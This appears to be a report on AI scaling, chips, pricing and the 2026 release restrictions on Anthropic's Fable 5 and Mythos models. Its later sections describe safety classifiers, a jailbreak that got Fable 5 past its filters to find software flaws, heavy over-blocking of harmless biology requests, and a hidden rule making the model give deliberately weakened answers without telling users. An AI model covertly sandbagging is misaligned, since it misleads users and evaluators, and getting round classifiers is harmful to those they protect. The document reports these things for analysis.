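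Analysts often multiply such gains together, but here that greatly overstates the combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the newer choices at once, they measured a gain of 1.33, while multiplying the individual results gave 3.55. With the step from the LSTM included, the measured gain was 7.9 and the product was 21.7. They compare testing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts do not suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

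The early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. The refinements that separate the two therefore save a roughly constant share of compute at any scale. The switch from LSTMs was the only architectural change in the experiments whose benefit clearly grew with scale.

### A training rule that failed only at scale

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that model size should grow as C^0.73 and training text as only C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

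In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each when compute grows tenfold. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, over 7 points more than Gopher. It also needs about a quarter of Gopher's computation per token to run.

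The earlier study had gone wrong partly because it used the same schedule of training steps for every run. A model that stopped early had not reached the final stage of small adjustments, so training on less text looked worse than it really was. Many of its models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. At that scale the mistake hardly matters, as a formula from Gundlach and colleagues shows:

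| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | About 18 |

The formula assumes that the 2022 scaling law is exactly right and that developers strictly followed the 2020 rule, though some probably did not.

The 2022 rule comes to about 20 training tokens per parameter, but developers now deliberately exceed that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Training takes about three times as much calculation per token as running the model, so once customers have used three times as many tokens as the model trained on, running it has taken about as much calculation as training it. The best design therefore depends on expected demand as well as the scaling law.

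### How much of a decade's progress this explains

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the total gain from better methods by fitting a trend to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even with generous estimates from other studies. They then extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget.

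| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 to 2022 rule for size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so it makes sense to measure their shares on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, two changes account for 88% of the total gain, and the total accounts for about 81% of the earlier estimate. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and errors in the extrapolation could all contribute.

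The extrapolation is very long. The largest model in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times the compute used to train it. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes the estimate of 22,000. The two large changes account for most of the gain in either case, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

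The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which favors LSTMs because they do relatively well on short texts.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that share an improved design but are trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout, with no growth. The growth relative to LSTMs requires only rising budgets, not new inventions, so a steady trend in efficiency could largely reflect steady growth in spending.

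### Why such advances are hard to recognise early

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 in the small experiments, about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and, by extrapolation, several hundred or more by 2023. Someone with a large budget in 2017 could already see that it was a major improvement, but predicting how far the advantage would grow in the years before ChatGPT was much harder. An advance of this kind changes the slope on a chart of progress, and its effect builds up over years instead of appearing on the date of publication.

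A method can even look worse at first. From the formulas above, the two methods perform equally well when

C = (b/a)^(1/(β−α))

Suppose a new method has the Transformer's exponent, the old one has the LSTM's, and b is four times a. The crossover comes at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation. The new method would score worse in every test that a university or small company could afford, and researchers would probably drop it. A team can still learn something from small tests by training models of several sizes and comparing slopes as well as scores, but slopes estimated from small models are uncertain.

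Spending decisions therefore affect which technical advances people notice and how much those advances are worth. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a limit on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, would also slow progress in methods. Large developers would also have gained far more from the past decade's ideas than small developers. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the improvement in methods may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

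### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through all of the parameters. Most of these are in feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after attention has gathered information from the others. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have many more parameters without much more computation per token, although all of them still have to be in memory.

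An early study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), found that the advantage of routing shrank as models grew, though it projected that some advantage would remain beyond 900 billion parameters. Its experiments held the amount of training text fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues, who had just found a similar flaw in the 2020 scaling rule, warned that this could understate the advantage.

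In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied both the amount of training text and the size of the experts, and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with scale. In their fits, the part of the error that comes from limited text falls faster for mixture-of-experts models as text is added, with an exponent of 0.147 compared with 0.127 for dense models, so holding the amount of text fixed hides much of the advantage. They predicted that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the ratio would exceed 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. Their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, so the second figure is a long extrapolation.

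The Ling team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, tested a prediction of this kind in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team fitted a scaling law to more than 300 models and predicted a more than sevenfold reduction in compute at 10²² FLOP. They then trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for any one token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, while using less than a seventh of the compute.

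That result is stronger evidence that the saving is large than that it keeps growing. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law and leave the exponents unchanged. Under those conditions, the gain would level off. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts with only a factor of 2, based on a cautious reading of older studies.

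### State-space and hybrid models

Like an LSTM, state-space models such as Mamba carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, but their updates have a mathematical form that allows parallel training. Linear attention, a related method, achieves a similar result by simplifying attention so that it also needs only a fixed-size summary.

How much computation these methods save depends on the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a Transformer with L layers of width d, reading a text of n tokens, does about 2N + 2Lnd operations per token, where N is roughly 12Ld². The second term counts the operations for comparing tokens, and it equals the first when n = 12d. For a width of 8,192, that happens at about 98,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens the comparisons add only 1%, so replacing attention saves almost nothing. At a million tokens they take ten times as much computation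 as everything else. Replacing attention is therefore valuable for long reasoning and large documents, though it offered little when models read a page or two at a time.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested a modern LSTM that can train in parallel. In 672 training runs, with models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, the LSTM had a lower error than a dense Transformer at every compute budget the team compared. Some members of the team work at NXAI, which publishes the xLSTM code, and the team did not compare the LSTM with mixture-of-experts models. Still, given this result, the gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between Transformers and the LSTMs of the 2010s does not show that running summaries are inferior in general.

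A fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail of a long text, so developers often build hybrid models, in which some layers keep a running summary and others use attention to look up individual tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compared such a model with Olmo 3, a similar Transformer, and found that the hybrid learned more efficiently and performed better on long texts.

### What the leading open models use

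*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of 22 September 2026 (open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download). Eight of them give a good idea of the range.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | How it handles context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Three running-summary layers for each attention layer |
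| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Three running-summary layers for each attention layer |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Two kinds of compressed attention |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 60 layers of attention to nearby tokens, 10 to the whole text |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 40 billion | Attention to selected tokens |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 3 layers of full attention, 57 of selective attention |
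| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | Full attention |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | Three running-summary layers for each attention layer |

All eleven models except the smallest, Qwen3.8-27B, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, as mixture-of-experts models do. Five have running-summary layers, all of them forms of linear attention. None uses Mamba, though Nvidia's Nemotron family does, including Nemotron 3 Super, which *HydraHead* (2026) cites as a mixture-of-experts hybrid. All eleven keep some way of looking up individual tokens. The comparison does not cover the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

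Mixture-of-experts is close to standard among large open models, but developers still disagree about how to handle context. In a wider sample by Tan and colleagues, no model from 2022 or 2023 combined different methods of handling context, but 36% of those from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 63% of those from 2026. These figures include models that only combine different forms of attention. Some developers have also switched methods. MiniMax began with a mixture of linear and full attention, went back to full attention alone, and then adopted selective attention. Alibaba's Qwen models moved from full attention towards running summaries.

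## How chips decide which ideas run and which products are affordable

The architecture comparisons above count operations, but developers pay for chips by the hour, and a chip can do some kinds of calculation many times faster than others. Two methods that need the same number of operations can therefore differ greatly in cost. Most researchers have to use whatever chips are on the market.

### The hardware lottery

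The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea sometimes wins "because it is suited to the available software and hardware", even if a rival is just as good. In Hooker's account, most breakthroughs in computing needed several things in place at once, and the lack of any one could stop them. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s but struggled to make parts that were precise enough. Others had to rediscover several of his ideas a century later.

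Specialised chips favour some ideas because they speed up some operations more than others. Neural networks spend most of their running time on matrix multiplication, which means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Suppose a new chip does this 20 times faster than an old one but does everything else at the same speed. A network that spends 99% of its time on matrix multiplication now runs about 17 times faster, since 1/(0.99/20 + 0.01) ≈ 17. A network that spends only half its time on it runs 1.9 times faster. If both took equally long on the old chip, the second now takes nearly nine times as long as the first.

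Neural networks were themselves once poorly suited to the available chips. Backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each parameter in a multi-layer network, dates from the 1960s, and by 1989 researchers were using it to train networks on images. Most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers, which pass data to and from memory through a single narrow channel. Training a network with many layers quickly overloaded that channel. A few companies and laboratories built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most suited programs based on logical rules, and there were too few customers to pay for better ones.

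Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, apply the same simple operation to many numbers at once, which is useful for both drawing images and matrix multiplication. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The right chip had made neural networks much cheaper to train, although larger collections of labelled images also became available in those years. The timing of the breakthrough was hard to predict partly because gamers' spending had funded the chips.

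Capsule networks, by contrast, did not suit GPUs. Their inventors wanted to fix two weaknesses of the usual image networks, which cope badly with rotated objects and lose track of how an object's parts fit together. In a capsule network, small groups of neurons represent the parts and send their results to whichever larger groups agree with them. This routing is hard to express as large matrix multiplications. Hooker cites work by Barham and Isard, who found that capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips, TPUs.

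Capsule networks might have failed even on ideal chips. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and ideas that researchers abandon early leave few results to study. There is therefore better evidence that chips affect when an idea succeeds than that they determine which idea eventually wins.

### Chips also change to suit ideas

*First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 paper on the history of language research, objects that researchers can influence the design of hardware, and that new tools usually come from the approach that already dominates a field. Google designed its TPUs for neural networks after those networks had become useful. Hooker also expected future chips to support ways of compressing networks that the chips of 2020 handled badly.

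Researchers also adapt their ideas to chips, as they did when they redesigned running summaries for parallel training. A successful design does not depend on one manufacturer, either. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. But all three specialise in matrix multiplication, so this variety would not help a method that needs a different operation.

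Manufacturers have good reason not to design a chip for an idea until it has customers. Hooker reported that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and that the chip pays for itself only if people need it for more than three years. A new method therefore has to succeed first on chips designed for rival methods. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that specialised chips speed up work on Transformers but may lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage at once and improves it over several rounds. The case for specialised chips is convincing for ideas that have already succeeded, but these chips offer little help to an idea that nobody can yet test cheaply.

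### Memory speed and number precision

GPUs made it much cheaper to train networks, but the channel between processor and memory is still a bottleneck when a model writes an answer. For each token of the answer, the chip has to fetch every active parameter, or weight, from memory, and it then does only about two operations with each one. The speed for a single user therefore has a simple upper limit:

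tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (active weights × bytes per weight)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. A model with 100 billion active weights, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), needs 200 gigabytes of data for every token. If the memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, the limit is 8 × 10¹² / (2 × 10¹¹) = 40 tokens a second. If the chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, its arithmetic circuits could handle 10,000 tokens a second, so they are idle more than 99% of the time.

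Doubling the memory bandwidth doubles the limit, and so does storing each weight in half as many bits, though this makes the weights less precise. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and an 8-bit number can take 256. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the 16 values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.337 is rounded to 0.3. With 256 values, it is rounded to about 0.335. Networks tolerate many small errors like these, but coarse rounding can make answers worse, so developers have to test each model at the lower precision.

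| Bits per weight | Data fetched per token | Speed limit | Time for a 20,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 GB | 40 tokens a second | 8 min 20 s |
| 8 | 100 GB | 80 tokens a second | 4 min 10 s |
| 4 | 50 GB | 160 tokens a second | 2 min 5 s |

Lower precision also saves space. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, the largest of the open models described above, take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, so a company needs far fewer chips to hold the 4-bit version.

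The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly that one fetch of the weights can serve many users. If 100 people use the chip at once, each can still get 40 tokens a second, and the chip produces 4,000 in total. If the chip costs $4 an hour, a million tokens cost about $28 with one user and 28 cents with 100. In this example, the speed of the chip's arithmetic becomes the limit at about 250 users. Sharing works less well in a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' tokens use different experts and the chip has to fetch more of the weights.

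The formula also ignores the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which the chip must fetch too. Users generally cannot share these because their texts differ. A simple Transformer with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² weights and stores 2Ld numbers for each earlier token, so the two amounts are equal after 6d tokens, which halves the speed limit. For a width of 8,192, this happens at about 49,000 tokens. This slowdown is one reason developers compress attention or replace some of it with running summaries.

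Other omitted factors can raise or lower the speed. Large models need several chips, which add bandwidth but lose time exchanging data. A small model can draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which can raise the speed above the limit in the table.

### From running cost to product

Developers' prices include research costs and any profit, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of running a model, but they do show what a customer or product team has to pay. *Claude Model Pricing* lists Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, and *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of the company's most capable generally available model.

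| Model | Million input tokens | Million output tokens | One 20,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | $0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.80 |

Output costs five times as much as input for both models. This may be because a model can read many input tokens together but has to write its output one token at a time. Customers pay less when the system can reuse stored work. For example, a coding agent might make 100 requests that each include the same 100,000 tokens of code. Sending that code would cost $80 at Fable 5.2's full input price. If the system stores the text after the first request, rereading it costs 2.5% of the normal price, and the total falls to about $3. A saving this large can make a product affordable without any change in the model's capability.

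With subscriptions, the developer has to cover the cost of heavy use, because a heavy user pays the same fee as a light one. At list price, $20 buys 25 answers of 20,000 tokens from Fable 5.2, less than one a day for a month. Giving 100 million people one such answer a day would cost $80 million a day. To reach everyone, a developer therefore needs a cheaper model or a way to save the expensive one for hard questions. GPT-5's automatic switcher made the second option possible.

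Anthropic currently reserves its Claude Fable models mainly for people who pay more. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the free plan does not include them. Pro subscribers must pay for each use, apart from temporary offers. The more expensive Max and Ultra plans include the models, but subscribers can use no more than half of their weekly allowance on them.

### How Anthropic rationed Claude

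Companies can ration scarce chips through usage limits as well as high prices. In March 2026, Anthropic made the five-hour allowances on its free, Pro and Max plans run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported an Anthropic employee's estimate that about 7% of all users, and about 2% of subscribers to the largest Max plan, would hit limits they would not have hit before.

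By mid-May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, on paid plans and ended the agent's peak-hour restriction for Pro and Max subscribers. The timing suggests that the limits reflected a real shortage of chips and were not simply a way to sell more expensive plans.

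The problem returned when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. Subscribers would have the model at no extra cost for only about two weeks, and would then have to pay for each use until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again.

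Competition changed that plan. From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Max plans, at $100 or $200 a month, but not in the $20 Pro plan. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made it impossible to charge Max prices for a subscription that lacked Anthropic's best model. He also wondered whether Anthropic would have to take GPUs away from training to serve these customers. At the same time, a temporary bonus expired and regular limits fell by a third, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Anthropic had to ration Fable because of the chip shortage, but competition and the company's own choices determined who got it.

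### The end of Sora

OpenAI's Sora app, which made short videos from written descriptions, shows how a product can be shut down even though its technology works. The app launched in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Late that year, OpenAI limited free users to six videos a day. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* quotes a message that Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, wrote at the time, "Our GPUs are melting". In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app and withdraw the interface that let other companies use the model.

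OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the app cost $1 million a day to run. OpenAI wanted the computing capacity for its coding and business products, and Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* cites the Journal's finding that the bill itself was not the reason for the closure. When chips are scarce, a company has to consider what it could earn by using them elsewhere, so it may close even a product that covers its costs.

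OpenAI had other reasons besides scarce chips to close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen by 45% by January and that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus as competition from Anthropic and Google grew. If the app had stayed as popular as it was early on, OpenAI might have found the chips for it. Closing it also ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney. The research team continued to work on simulating the physical world for robotics, so OpenAI kept the capability after dropping the product.

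### A shortage that will outlast the current models

Demand for an AI product can multiply within weeks, but new chips and the factories that make them take years to build. Anthropic could add capacity quickly in May because Colossus 1 already existed, and the deal only moved chips from one user to another. In other agreements, Amazon promised nearly one gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026, and Google and Broadcom promised five gigawatts that would begin to arrive in 2027. Chinese developers also face American export controls on advanced chips.

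Memory is now one of the tightest limits. AI chips and the servers around them need a lot of it, and they compete with phones and personal computers for the same manufacturing capacity. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that memory costs rose about 350% in a year, to roughly four and a half times their previous level. According to IDC's December figures, cited in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026), supply agreements and fixed orders for AI account for about half of the available capacity for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and NAND, which stores data when the power is off.

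| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | About 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Average smartphone price | About $455 | About $585 | $682 |

Higher memory costs affect cheap phones most, because their makers have little profit to absorb the increase. On these figures, phones under $200 fall from about 42% of the market in 2025 to 19% in 2027. IDC expects personal computer shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and another 11.2% in 2027.

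Even specialists find the course of the shortage hard to predict. In August, IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by a record 16.7% in 2026 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). By December, it expected a smaller fall of 14% but had cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones. Some manufacturers had raised production because they expected tighter supplies, which may have moved some shipments from 2027 into 2026.

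Gangwar reports that IDC expects new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first, and the shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028. Some industry sources expect it to last until 2029 or 2030. The shortage also makes it harder to run models on phones instead of in data centres. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes of memory, which has become much more expensive.

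## How developers, governments and courts decide what is released

A shortage of chips limits how many people can use a model, but a developer may also hold back a model it has the capacity to run. Governments can ask for a delay or order a withdrawal, and copyright owners can sue. Several such restrictions applied to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models within three months in 2026.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

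On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

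Attackers and defenders could both use such a model, so Anthropic tried to give the defenders a head start. It offered Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, so the restriction could only delay attackers' access to them while defenders made repairs.

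On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had filters on dangerous subjects. Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity filters, went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguard sufficient for a public version. The model had not become less capable, but Anthropic said its filters had improved.

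| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Eleven partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5); approved organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls | No customers |
| 26 June | The government approves a partial return of Mythos 5 | Some US organisations (Mythos 5) |
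| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public worldwide (Fable 5) |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its programme for security professionals | Approved applicants (Mythos 5.1, a later version) |

### How classifiers pass requests to a weaker model

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation while the main model works on it. For the biology classifier, Anthropic's staff write rules that separate permitted from restricted content, then train the classifier on examples they prepare using those rules. If the classifier detects a restricted request or a restricted answer from Fable 5, the system stops Fable 5 from replying. A weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch the filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means using Claude's answers to train a competing model.

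Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate differed greatly between users. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. If 3% of all sessions were about biology and nearly all of those triggered the filters, the average would be only about 3%, but biologists would hardly ever get an answer.

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It stops about 20,000 harmless requests. A stricter classifier that catches 99 dangerous requests but wrongly flags 5% of the rest stops about 50,000, so it blocks 30,000 more harmless requests to catch four more dangerous ones. Anthropic chose the strict side of this trade-off for Fable 5. It also began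 to store all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks, which some business customers disliked.

The filters' strictness seems to have made them hard to defeat. Outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of restricted behaviour at once, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief test.

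Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. Instead, most people got the model in June, while biologists had requests sent to a weaker model. An update on 7 August reduced these diversions by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so professional researchers still could not rely on Fable 5.

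Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity filter. *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding agent can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than before. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the public version search for software flaws, but not write code that exploits them.

Two scores in the same announcement give an estimate of how much the filters lower benchmark results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, because a weaker model completed some of Fable's tasks. An analyst who tracked only public products would have underestimated the model's capability on this test by about five points.

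### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 applied one of its restrictions without telling the user. If someone asked for help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, the model would give a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic disclosed this only in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, cites the company's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

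Anthropic hid the filter for a technical reason. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer. A hidden filter can target fewer requests, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with few mistakes.

AI researchers protested within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Another, practical objection is that a user who receives a weakened answer may conclude that the model cannot do the task, and a researcher testing the model could record its capabilities incorrectly.

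The day after the launch, Anthropic responded to the protest by apologising and promising to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and software developers using the model's programming interface would receive a reason for each refusal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic kept the restriction because its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models, and because it does not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in chips and the software that runs them.

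### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic cut off every customer from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export control directive at 5:21 that afternoon. The directive prohibited access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for Americans too.

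The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the demonstration succeeded, even the small Haiku 4.5. By this account, the technique had not revealed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

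Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

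Government officials described the dispute differently. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an anonymous White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to the same article, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter ending the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5. So the settlement covered much more than one jailbreak. In an open letter, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view of the original finding. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it had other grounds for concern.

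### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an order that set up a gentler procedure. An earlier draft would have given agencies 90 days to test new models before their public release. Trump called off the signing of that draft in May, hours before the ceremony, and told reporters that it might harm the American lead over China, as described in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The text he signed is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design the following process within 60 days:

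1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model that it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

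The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on the time between those two releases.

Shortening the review made a considerable difference. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, it grows by about 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90. By the time a product held for 90 days reached customers, the laboratories would already have something much better. Reviewers would also have had more models to assess at once. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) mentions a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, a 90-day review would keep about six models in the queue at any time, and a 30-day review about two.

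Federal testing before release predated the order. CAISI had worked with Anthropic for nearly two years, and AI Law Wiki (2026) records that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May. The order added an official threshold, a period for government access and a government role in choosing early users.

### Voluntary in law and in practice

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But on 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

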